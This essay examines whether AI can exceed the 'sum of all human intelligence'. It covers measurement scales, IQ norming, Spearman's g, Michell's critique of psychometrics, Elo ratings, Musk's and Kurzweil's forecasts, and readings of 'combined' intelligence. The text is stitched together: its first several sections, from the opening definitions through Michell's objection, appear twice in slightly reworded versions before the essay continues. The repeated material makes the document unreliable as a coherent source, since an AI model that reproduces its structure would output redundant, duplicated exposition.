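# Measuring Machine Intelligence Against Combined Human Intelligence, and What Game-Playing Programs Show

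## What it takes to measure intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with programs that do tasks people need thought to do, such as playing games, proving theorems or answering questions. Researchers have compared these programs with people since the field began, mostly by testing one program against one person, often the best in the world at the task. A more ambitious comparison is between a machine and all people together. Elon Musk has forecast that AI will exceed the sum of all human intelligence, and some definitions of superintelligence (a system that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks) also use groups of people as the standard.

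"Combined human intelligence", the intelligence of many or all people taken together, could mean the total of everyone's individual scores, the best performance that any living person can give, or what people achieve when they organise themselves and work on a problem jointly. The choice of meaning can change the result of a comparison, because a machine could beat every person singly at some task and still lose to a well-run team. The word "sum" points to total scores, which is the reading that asks most of measurement. We can speak of the total weight of a village's people because weighing them together on a weighbridge gives the same result as weighing them singly and adding up, but there is no equivalent of the weighbridge for intelligence.

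### Order, differences and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how much information their numbers carry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, his classification was generally accepted, although scholars continued to debate its implications.

On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. Finishing places in a race show that the runner in second place beat the runner in third, but not by how much, and adding places together is meaningless. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too, but the zero point is a convention. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios stay the same when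 the unit changes. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether they are measured in metres or inches.

The Fahrenheit conversion illustrates a general test. Each type of scale permits certain changes to its numbers without loss of information. A ratio scale permits multiplying every number by the same positive constant, an interval scale also permits adding the same amount to every number, and an ordinal scale permits any change that keeps the order. If a permitted change makes a true statement false, the statement was about the numbering, not the objects.

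Measurement scales can improve as methods do. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which materials scratch which, so its numbers show only their order of hardness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* lists later methods that measure hardness on a ratio scale. The lack of a unit for intelligence today therefore does not prove that there could never be one.

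### What adding requires

A builder who lays a two-metre rod end to end with a three-metre rod has five metres of rod. This depends on being able to combine rods physically, and on the result having a length equal to the sum of the other two. Weights heaped in one pan of a balance add in the same way, as do the resistances of resistors connected in series. The physicist Norman Campbell based what he called fundamental measurement on operations of this kind. They must work like addition, in that the whole exceeds each part and neither the order nor the grouping of the parts makes a difference.

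Many familiar attributes do not add when things are combined. Pouring a bucket of water at 30 degrees into another bucket at 30 degrees adds the volumes, but the water stays at 30 degrees.

Quantities can be added without physically combining the things measured. Two bank balances can be added, and so can two counts of objects, provided that no object appears in both counts. That condition matters for minds because people know many of the same things. Two people who each know 20,000 English words do not know 40,000 between them, since most of the words are the same. Much of what eight billion people know and can do overlaps like this, and for abilities, unlike items of knowledge, it is not clear what one would count.

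Rods can be laid end to end to add their lengths, but no single operation does the same for minds. Two people working together may solve a problem that neither could solve alone, or they may get in each other's way, depending on the problem and how they divide the work. On some tasks, such as searching a field, their contributions add up. On others, the group does as well as its best member, provided that the rest recognise a right answer when they hear it. Psychologists met the same difficulty long ago with sensations such as loudness, and Campbell concluded that nobody could measure them in the fundamental sense. Stevens defended the measurement of sensation against Campbell for years, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even he granted that sensations cannot be separated into pieces and laid end to end.

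### How an IQ score comes about

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the best-known score for human intelligence. Psychologists originally calculated it by estimating a child's mental age from a test, dividing that by the child's age in years and multiplying by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125. Modern tests still call the score an IQ but no longer calculate it this way.

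Today the publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large sample of people, ranks their raw scores, and assigns each rank the matching point on a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. (The standard deviation measures spread; about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) A person's IQ is 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that matches their rank, and is negative for those below the mean. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of the sample has z = 1 and an IQ of 115, and someone who does better than 97.7 per cent has z = 2 and an IQ of 130.

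An IQ is therefore a rank converted to another scale. The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. The psychologist Raymond Cattell chose 24 instead of 15 for one of his tests, so a person with an IQ of 130 would score 148 on it. When publishers revise a test, they draw a new sample and set its average back to 100, even though people in the new sample have usually done better on the old test than the earlier sample did. The bell curve is also a choice. If all eight billion people alive were ranked, the top person would have an IQ of about 195, because the curve puts only one person in eight billion that high. The score would be the same whether that person was slightly or far ahead of the runner-up. If a machine outperformed everyone, IQ could not express by how much.

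The gap between IQ scores of 100 and 115 equals the gap between 130 and 145 in standard deviations, but the two gaps may not represent equal differences in ability. The version of Stevens's table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reflects this doubt. It lists raw scores under ordinal scales, and standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark.

Eight billion people with an average IQ of 100 have a total IQ of 800 billion, but this total reflects only the number of people. Test publishers set the average at 100, so the total is always 100 times the population. If everyone on Earth became far better at reasoning overnight and publishers then adjusted the tests in the usual way, the total would not change. If publishers had instead set the average at zero, which would lose no information, humanity's total would be zero, and any slightly above-average child would exceed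 it. A claim that changes from false to true when the convention changes fails the test that the Fahrenheit example illustrated.

### What g describes

IQ tests combine very different tasks into one score, a practice whose justification goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman. His 1904 paper *General Intelligence* reported an experiment in which he tested how finely people could discriminate in three senses and had three judges grade the same people's intelligence. This gave nine correlations, each between one sense and one judge's grading. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation.) Spearman reasoned that if sensory discrimination and graded intelligence were unrelated, about half of the nine should be negative and about half should be smaller than 0.09. All nine were positive, the smallest was 0.25, and the average was 0.38. School subjects showed the same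 pattern more strongly. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and music correlated at 0.51.

Psychologists have found such positive correlations in one collection of mental tests after another. They summarise them with factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables that could account for the many observed correlations. The simplest model has one common variable, the general factor or g, and each test score consists of some amount of g plus a remainder specific to that test. A test's correlation with g is called its loading, and if the model holds, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. In Spearman's school data, classics had a loading of 0.958 and music 0.646. Their product is 0.62, and the observed correlation was 0.63. For French and mathematics, the product is 0.66 and the observed correlation was 0.67. One loading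 per subject reproduces the whole table of correlations quite well. Later and larger collections of tests needed further factors besides g, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a test.

None of this settles what g is. Spearman came to link it to "mental energy", as Science News' *Essence of g* recounts. His critic Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations would arise if the mind consisted of a great many small independent units and each test drew on a large sample of them. The tests would then overlap without any single ability behind them all.

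More important for a comparison with machines, g describes differences among the people tested. Factor analysis derives g from correlations between test scores, which require the scores to vary. If everyone tested were a genius with identical scores, there would be no correlations and therefore no g. A person's g is a standing relative to other people rather than an amount, so adding people's standings makes no more sense than adding their places in a race. Likewise, c, a proposed counterpart of g for groups, describes differences among the groups tested. The correlations found in a population also don't carry over to things outside it. In one Scottish sample, vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlated at 0.48, so a person's arithmetic was fair evidence about their vocabulary, but a pocket calculator's arithmetic is no evidence about its vocabulary.

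### Michell's objection

Some critics go further and doubt that mental abilities come in amounts at all. The most persistent is Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) divided measurement into two tasks: showing that an attribute is a quantity, and building procedures to estimate how much of it there is. He argued that psychologists had skipped the first task. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) accused the whole field of mental testing of taking its central hypothesis for granted and hiding this from itself.

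The argument depends on the difference between order and quantity. Levels of an attribute can be perfectly ordered, each clearly above or below the next, even if no level is the sum of two others in the way that five metres is the sum of two and three. Psychological theories sometimes explain why one test question is harder than another. But Michell points out that no theory explains what about a question, or about the thinking it requires, would make it demand exactly twice as much ability as another. Until one does, "twice as intelligent" has no meaning. He claims only that nobody knows whether abilities are quantities.

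The main reply came from item response theory, the approach that dominates current work on test models. Its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly as

P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β)),

where θ is the person's ability and β the question's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is one half. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, conceded that Michell's complaint applies to older test theory, which makes no predictions that data could contradict. Item response models do make such predictions, they argued, and researchers regularly reject a model because it fits badly. They admitted that nobody can test the hypothesis of quantity by itself. A test of the model is always a joint test of that hypothesis, of the shape of the curve, and of the assumption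 that a single ability lies behind all the answers. But scientists in every field test their hypotheses in bundles.

Michell was not persuaded, and replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. His 2008 paper adds two arguments of more substance. First, test builders usually throw out questions that don't fit the model, so a good fit shows little about the ability itself. Second, if one could remove every source of random error, each person would pass all questions below a certain difficulty and fail all those above it. That pattern gives only an order of people and questions, so the apparent quantities exist only while the data are noisy. Michell compares them to planets that an astronomer can see around a star through haze but that vanish when the haze clears.

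That is a problem for anyone who infers amounts of ability from a Rasch model, and I know of no reply in this exchange that resolves it.

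## What it takes to measure intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs to do work for which people need thought, such as playing games, proving theorems or answering questions. Researchers have compared these programs with people since the field began, mostly by setting one program against one person, often the best in the world at the task. A more ambitious test is whether a machine can be more intelligent than all people together. Elon Musk has forecast that AI will exceed the sum of all human intelligence, and some definitions of superintelligence (a system that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks) also compare the system with groups of people.

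Whether a machine is more intelligent than all humans combined depends on how intelligence is measured. To find out whether a lorry weighs more than all the people in a village, we can weigh the villagers together, or weigh them one by one and add up the results. Both methods give the same answer, which is why we can speak of the villagers' total weight. We have no equivalent way to measure people's intelligence together. "Combined human intelligence", the intelligence of many or all people taken together, could mean the total of everyone's individual scores, the best performance that any living person can give, or what people achieve when they organise themselves and work on a problem jointly. These meanings can lead to different conclusions, since a machine could beat every person singly at some task and still lose to a well-run team. The word "sum" suggests total scores, but a total makes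 sense only on certain kinds of scale.

### Order, differences and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how much information their numbers carry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, scholars generally approved of his classification but kept arguing about what follows from it.

On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. The runner who finishes second in a race beat the runner who finishes third, but their places don't show by how much, and adding places together is meaningless. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are also meaningful, but the zero point is a convention. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, yet 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. A ratio scale, such as length, has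 a true zero, so ratios stay the same when the unit changes. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or inches.

The Fahrenheit conversion illustrates a general test. Each type of scale permits certain changes to its numbers without loss of information. On a ratio scale, one may multiply every number by the same positive constant. On an interval scale, one may also add the same amount to every number. On an ordinal scale, one may change the numbers in any way that keeps their order. If a permitted change makes a true statement false, the statement was about the numbering rather than the objects.

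Scales can improve as methods do. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which materials scratch which, so its numbers give only the order of hardness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* lists later methods that put hardness on a ratio scale. The lack of a unit for intelligence today therefore does not prove that there could never be one.

### What adding requires

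Laying a two-metre rod end to end with a three-metre rod produces another object with a length, and that length is five metres, the sum of the other two. Weights add in the same way when placed together in one pan of a balance, as do the resistances of electrical resistors connected in series. The physicist Norman Campbell based what he called fundamental measurement on operations of this kind. They must behave like addition, in that the whole exceeds each part and neither the order nor the grouping of the parts makes a difference.

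Many familiar attributes don't add when objects are combined. If you pour a bucket of water at 30 degrees into another at 30 degrees, the volumes add, but the temperature stays at 30 degrees.

The operation need not be physical. Two bank balances can be added without physically combining any money, and two counts of objects can be added as long as no object appears in both. This condition matters for minds because two people who each know 20,000 English words know mostly the same words, so they do not know 40,000 between them. Much of what eight billion people know and can do overlaps like this, and for abilities, unlike items of knowledge, it is not even clear what to count.

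No single operation combines minds the way laying end to end combines rods. Two people working together may solve a problem that neither could solve alone, or they may get in each other's way, depending on the problem and how they divide the work. On some tasks contributions add up, as when people search a field. On others the group does as well as its best member, provided that the rest recognise a right answer when they hear it. Psychologists long ago had the same difficulty with sensations such as loudness, and Campbell concluded that nobody could measure them in the fundamental sense. Stevens defended the measurement of sensation against him but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, granted that sensations cannot be split into pieces and laid end to end.

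### How an IQ score comes about

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the best-known score for human intelligence. Psychologists originally calculated it by estimating a child's mental age from a test, dividing it by the child's age in years and multiplying by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125. Modern tests no longer use this division, but the score is still called IQ.

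Today a test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, ranks their raw scores, and assigns each rank the matching point on a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. (The standard deviation measures spread; about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) The formula is IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the point on the standard bell curve that has the same share of cases below it as the person's score has in the sample. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of the sample has z = 1 and an IQ of 115, while doing better than 97.7 per cent gives z = 2 and an IQ of 130.

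An IQ expresses a person's rank among other people. The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. The psychologist Raymond Cattell used a standard deviation of 24 for one of his tests, on which a person with an IQ of 130 would score 148. When publishers revise a test, they draw a new sample and set its average back to 100, even though people in the new sample usually do better on the old test than the earlier sample did. Fitting the scores to a bell curve is also a choice. If all eight billion people alive were ranked, the person at the top would have an IQ of about 195, because the curve places one person in eight billion above that score. The figure would be the same however far that person was ahead of the runner-up. A machine that outdid everybody would rank above the top person, but its IQ could not show how far above.

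The gap between IQ scores of 100 and 115 equals the gap between 130 and 145 in standard deviations, but the two gaps may not represent equal differences in ability. The version of Stevens's table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores under ordinal scales and standard scores, which include IQ scores, under interval scales with a question mark.

The sum of everyone's IQ scores measures how many people there are, not how intelligent they are. Test publishers set the average at 100, so the total is always 100 times the number of people, or 800 billion for eight billion people. If everyone on Earth became far better at reasoning overnight and publishers then adjusted the tests in the usual way, the total would stay the same. Publishers could also have set the average at zero without losing any information. Humanity's total would then be zero, and any child who scored slightly above average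 would exceed it.

### What g describes

IQ tests combine very different tasks into one score, and the justification for doing so goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he tested how finely people could discriminate in three senses and compared the results with three judges' gradings of the same people's intelligence, which gave nine correlations. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.) Spearman reasoned that if sensory discrimination and intelligence were unrelated, about half of the correlations should be negative and about half should be smaller than 0.09. All nine were positive, the smallest was 0.25, and the average was 0.38. School subjects showed the same pattern more strongly, with correlations of 0.83 between classics and French and 0.51 even between mathematics and music.

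Psychologists have found such positive correlations in many collections of mental tests. They summarise them using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved variables that could account for many observed correlations. The simplest model has one common variable, the general factor or g, and each test score consists of some amount of g plus a remainder specific to that test. A test's correlation with g is called its loading, and the model implies that the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. In Spearman's school data, classics had a loading of 0.958 and music 0.646. Their product is 0.62, and the observed correlation was 0.63. For French and mathematics, the product is 0.66 and the observed correlation was 0.67. One number per subject thus reproduces these correlations quite well. Later and larger collections of tests needed factors besides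 g, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a test.

None of this settles what g is. Spearman linked it to "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. His critic Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a single underlying ability. If the mind consisted of many small independent units and each test drew on a sample of them, the tests would correlate because their samples overlapped.

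More importantly for a comparison with machines, g describes differences among the people who took the tests. Factor analysis starts from correlations, and correlations need variation. In a population of identical geniuses, everyone would score the same, so there would be no correlations and no g. A person's standing on g is relative to other people, and standings can't be added up, just as places in a race can't. (The factor c, a proposed counterpart of g for groups, likewise describes differences among groups.) The pattern of correlations also doesn't carry over to things outside the population. In one Scottish sample, vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlated at 0.48, so a person's arithmetic was fair evidence about their vocabulary, but a pocket calculator's ability to do arithmetic is no evidence that it knows any words.

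### Michell's objection

Some critics go further and doubt that anyone has shown that mental abilities come in amounts. The most persistent is Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, divided measurement into two tasks, showing that an attribute is a quantity and building procedures to estimate how much of it there is. He argued that psychologists skipped the first task. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argued that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, takes for granted its central hypothesis that mental attributes are quantities, and defines its terms so that the question never comes up.

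Michell's argument depends on the difference between order and quantity. Levels of an attribute can be perfectly ordered, each clearly above or below the next, without any level being the sum of two others, as five metres is the sum of two and three. Psychological theories sometimes explain why one test question is harder than another, but Michell points out that none explains what about a question, or the thinking it requires, would make it demand exactly twice the ability of another. Until a theory does, "twice as intelligent" has no meaning. He claims that nobody knows whether abilities are quantities, not that they aren't.

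The main reply came from item response theory, an approach that models each answer to each question instead of the total score. Its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly as

P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β)),

where θ is the person's ability and β the question's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is one half. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, conceded that Michell's complaint applies to older test theory, which is largely untestable. Item response models do make predictions, they argued, and researchers regularly reject a model because it fits badly. They admitted that nobody can test the hypothesis of quantity by itself. A test of the model is always a joint test of that hypothesis, of the shape of the curve, and of the assumption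 that a single ability lies behind all the answers. But scientists in every field test their hypotheses in bundles.

Michell rejected this in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), replying that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. His 2008 paper makes two more substantial arguments. First, test builders usually throw out the questions that spoil the fit, so a good fit shows little about the ability itself. Second, if every source of random error were removed, each person would pass all questions up to a certain difficulty and fail all the harder ones. That pattern gives only an order of people and questions, so the apparent quantities exist only while the data are noisy. Michell compares them to planets that an astronomer seems to see around a star through haze, and that vanish when the haze clears. This is a problem for anyone who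 reads amounts of ability off a Rasch model. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reasonably treat error as an unavoidable part of testing, but that does not remove the problem.

Conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out in 1964, offers a more direct check. It is a method for finding additive structure where nothing can be laid end to end. An investigator varies two attributes together, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, and records how their joint effects, here the volumes, are ordered. If the orders satisfy certain consistency conditions, both attributes can be given numbers whose contributions add. A person's ability and a question's easiness might combine like this to produce correct answers. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), researchers who tried the method found considerable violations of the conditions in answers to a parole questionnaire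 but not in intelligence test data from Danish troops. The Danish result is some evidence that the ability tested is a quantity, but many of the comparisons would come out the same way if it were merely ordered. Michell shows that the informative comparisons are between a more able person on a harder question and a less able person on an easier one. Defenders of Rasch's approach object that any exact condition will fail with enough data, so Michell's standard would permanently rule out psychological measurement (*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*).

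Much practical testing can go on without an answer because, as Sijtsma and colleagues observe in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, decisions based on tests are often yes-or-no or need only a coarse ordering. Even if item response theory were fully vindicated, it would not help us measure the sum of human intelligence. A Rasch model combines one person's ability with one question's difficulty, but it does not add one person's ability to another's.

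### Elo ratings

Chess players have a number for skill that avoids some of these troubles, because it refers to nothing except results. The Elo rating, which bears the name of the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

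expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

This is Rasch's curve with a different unit and with the opponent in place of the test question. For d = 200, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. For d = 800, it is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. The score cannot exceed 1, so it does not rise in proportion to d. Quadrupling the difference reduces the weaker player's expected share from about 24 points in 100 to about one.

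Differences carry meaning here, and in a way that games can check. If Anna is 200 points above Ben and Ben is 200 above Carla, then Anna should score 0.91 against Carla, the figure for d = 400. The ratings themselves have no natural zero. Add 1,000 to every player's rating and each prediction stays exactly as it was, so a player rated 3000 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1500. (The expected score between them is lopsided beyond anything that "twice" suggests: the weaker player would get about one point in 5,600 games.)

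Comparing sums of ratings doesn't work either, because the result can change when the same number is added to every rating. Suppose two players are each rated 1500 and a program is rated 3500. The program's rating exceeds the players' total of 3000. If 1,000 is added to each rating, the players' total becomes 5000 and the program's rating becomes 4500, so the players now come out ahead even though nobody's play has changed.

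To find out how strong two players are together, we would have to have them consult at one board and play. Adding their ratings doesn't measure this, even on a different scale. A lead of about 120 points corresponds to an expected score of two to one, so we could define that lead as "twice as strong" and add strengths on the new scale. Two players rated 1500 would then equal one player rated about 1620 instead of 3000. The definition is consistent, but neither figure is based on how two players perform when they consult.

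### One task or many

An Elo rating also covers only one game. Narrow superiority means being better than every person at one task or a small set of tasks, while general capability means competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how chess, once a proxy for thinking, lost much of that standing after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) calls Deep Blue "clearly quite narrow" and defines superintelligence as AI that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people could compete with in any practically important domain. To put general capability into one number, somebody has to choose the tasks and their weights. The Legg–Hutter score, for example, averages success over all computable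 tasks and gives simpler ones more weight. Choosing other tasks or weights may reverse the ranking of two systems.

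## The forecast that AI will exceed the sum of all human intelligence

In June 2026 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote on the social network X that the number of people and their access to tools had always limited human genius, and that moving into space would remove that limit. Elon Musk, whose companies include X and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, replied, "AI probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 years." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the exchange in *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*, as did Ratnam (2026) on 22 June in *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity*.

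Diamandis had argued that more people means more invention, which may be why Musk answered with a forecast about the sum of human intelligence. Musk did not say what he would add up, or what test would show in 2030 or 2031 whether he had been right. In July he repeated the forecast, with a date about five years away, in the interview on which The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* is based. According to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026), he added that AI would be able to do everything better than humans, "apart from being human, perhaps". That is a separate claim, which someone could check task by task without working out a total.

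### Dates and wordings since 2024

Musk has forecast the same event since at least March 2024, when he responded to a podcast clip of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to match any person by 2029. Musk expected AI to reach that level within a year, and he expected an AI smarter than all humans combined by 2029, FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* reported. A month later he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed all humans in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of such forecasts, quotes the passage in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

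In October 2024 Musk told a conference in Riyadh that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and "what all humans can do combined" about three years after that, which would be 2028 or 2029 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). By January 2026 he was "confident" of a 2030 date (Fortune, 2026). In Davos that same month, he gave 2030 or 2031 as the date for AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively" (World Economic Forum transcript).

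Between March 2024 and July 2026, Musk moved the date from 2029 to about 2031, so the event was about five years away when he made each forecast. He also moved his date for an AI smarter than any single person, from 2025 to the end of 2026 or 2027. Marcus thinks Musk habitually and quietly pushes dates back in a direction that suits his share prices, and says Musk never answered two offers of a million-dollar bet. The delays are a reason to distrust Musk's dates, but they are weaker evidence about whether the event will happen, since a forecast this large would still be remarkable if it came true two years late.

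The changes of wording matter more here because total computing power, the things that all humans can do, and humanity acting collectively are different standards. Fortune (2024) summarised the Tangen interview as a forecast of AI smarter than every human on earth, a description that could fit a system able to beat each person individually but not everyone together.

In September 2026, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a similar comparison to explain superintelligence. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he asked readers to imagine an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, "smarter than all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us", and said this "would certainly count". He did not say that a less capable AI would not count. The same article quotes a petition from the Future of Life Institute,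 a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, about AI that outperforms "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Here, "all humans" could mean each human or everybody together. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good had required only that a machine surpass any one person, however clever, while Google DeepMind now uses groups of experts as the comparison.

Tegmark's mention of a cluster shows that the comparison has to combine machines as well as people. Comparing one program with eight billion people is different from comparing all the world's AI systems with them, and Musk's "AI" could mean either.

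### Kurzweil's sum of brains

Computation is one thing that people and machines both do and that really does add up: two identical computers perform twice as many calculations per second as one. Kurzweil built a forecast on it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and the human race at 10 billion brains:

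10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the argument. In the early 2030s, Kurzweil reckoned, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of a thousand, so one year's new computers would supply

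10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second,

the same as the whole human race. (AI Impacts gives this as the bottom of a range that runs up to 10²⁹.) By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶, and a trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵. That is a billion times the human total, and it agrees with what Kurzweil says of 2045, the year for which he forecast the "Singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability.

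Musk's forecast of 2030 or 2031 is close to the year in which Kurzweil expected machines to match the sum of human intelligence. Kurzweil placed the transformation more than a decade after machines pass that total. According to AI Impacts, he thought that the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough.

Kurzweil's dates do not depend much on his estimate of the brain's computing power. In the Edge interview *The Singularity*, he used 2 × 10¹⁶, twice the appendix's figure. The appendix

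shows the price of one brain's worth of computing falling from a thousand dollars around 2023 to one cent around 2037, a factor of 100,000 in 14 years, or ten every 2.8 years. At that pace, if the brain did a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil assumed, his dates would be about eight years later.

Kurzweil gives every brain the same 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so his total for humanity measures population, as the total of everyone's IQ scores does. A newborn adds as much to it as a professor of physics. The total would be the same if nobody had invented writing, or if no two people had ever met. Similarly, a computer can make as many calculations per second running a useless program as running the best chess engine. Computing power limits what a program can do in a given time, but it doesn't determine how well the program does it. Kurzweil knew this. He said in the Edge interview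 that many observers accepted that the hardware would arrive, and that the controversial question was whether we would have the software.

Musk's own growth figures lead to a similar conclusion. On the podcast that Fortune covered, he expected AI to improve tenfold a year. At that rate, going from one person's worth of intelligence to eight billion people's would take almost ten years, but Musk usually leaves only three or four years between the AI that beats any one person and the AI that beats everyone. The figures can fit if the first AI to beat any one person runs in 800,000 copies from the start, since four years of tenfold growth would bring the total to eight billion. Companies can copy software, so this is not a strange assumption. But the forecast would then depend on having enough chips and electricity to run the copies, and no single copy would need to become smarter than the best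 human.

### What "combined" can mean

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' efforts combine into a group result. Shovelling snow and searching a field are additive tasks. Solving a riddle is disjunctive, because only one member needs to get it. Climbing a mountain on a single rope is conjunctive, because everyone has to manage it and the slowest climber sets the pace.

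A small example puts numbers on several of the possible readings. Three people and a machine take a test of ten problems. Ann solves problems 1 to 6, Ben solves 4 to 8, and Cal solves 1, 2, 7 and 8. The machine solves seven.

| Reading of "combined" | Ann, Ben and Cal | The machine, with 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 15 | loses |
| Average score | 5 | wins |
| Best individual | 6 | wins |
| Majority vote | 7 | ties |
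| Everything that at least one person solves | 8 | loses |
| Only what all three solve | 0 | wins |

No one could score 15 on a ten-problem test. The sum is that high because two people solve each of seven problems, and it counts those problems twice. Even a machine that solved all ten would score lower, and adding more people of any ability above zero would raise the total further. Sums suit work such as clearing snow, where a second person's effort is still useful after the first person's, but a second solution to the same test problem isn't needed. If intelligence simply adds, enough mice would also equal a mathematician. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes a user on X who made a related complaint about Musk's June post, saying the claim might be like saying that all mammals together have more intelligence than all humans, "possibly true but meaningless".

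The average has the opposite defect. It stays at 5 if a thousand more people with the same mix of abilities join, so it doesn't combine anyone. The best individual is Ann, with six, and there the other two contribute nothing. In a majority vote the group loses problem 3, because only Ann has it right and one vote in three is not a majority. It still does better than Ann, since Ben and Cal together carry problems 7 and 8. (Crowds have played chess against champions by voting on each move.)

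The union of their abilities, counting every problem that at least one person can solve, is eight. This disjunctive reading holds only if the group recognises right answers. The conjunctive reading counts only the problems that everyone can solve, and it gives zero because at least one person fails each problem. That would be an odd meaning for "combined human intelligence", but some real achievements do depend on everyone succeeding, as when a secret stays safe only if everyone who knows it keeps it.

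Two groups can also rank differently under these readings. Replacing Ben and Cal with two more people exactly like Ann raises the sum from 15 to 18 and the average from 5 to 6, but lowers the union from 8 to 6. Jephte Ioudom, who founded a software consultancy, told Nairametrics that AI would not surpass human intelligence because no two human brains are the same. This argument from variety has some force for the union, but it has no bearing on a sum, to which a hundred identical people contribute as much as a hundred different people with the same scores.

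Two further readings have no row in the table because nobody can calculate them from individual scores. One is a coordinated organisation, in which people divide the work, check each other and discuss. Ann, Ben and Cal might score below six if Cal is wrong but persuasive. They might score nine if problem 9 needs a fact that only Ann knows and a method that only Ben knows. Steiner wrote that a group's actual productivity is its potential productivity minus the losses from faulty process. Those losses are likely to be heavy in a group of eight billion. No such organisation exists to compare with the machine, and the nearest examples are companies, governments and scientific fields.

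The other reading is civilisation with its tools, which include libraries, laboratories and computers. This is the most generous standard. If the tools include AI, then AI cannot beat civilisation at solving problems, because people could give each problem to the AI and submit its answer. If the tools exclude every computer, AI is being compared with roughly the civilisation of the 1930s, but with a larger population. Anyone who uses this reading therefore has to specify which tools count.

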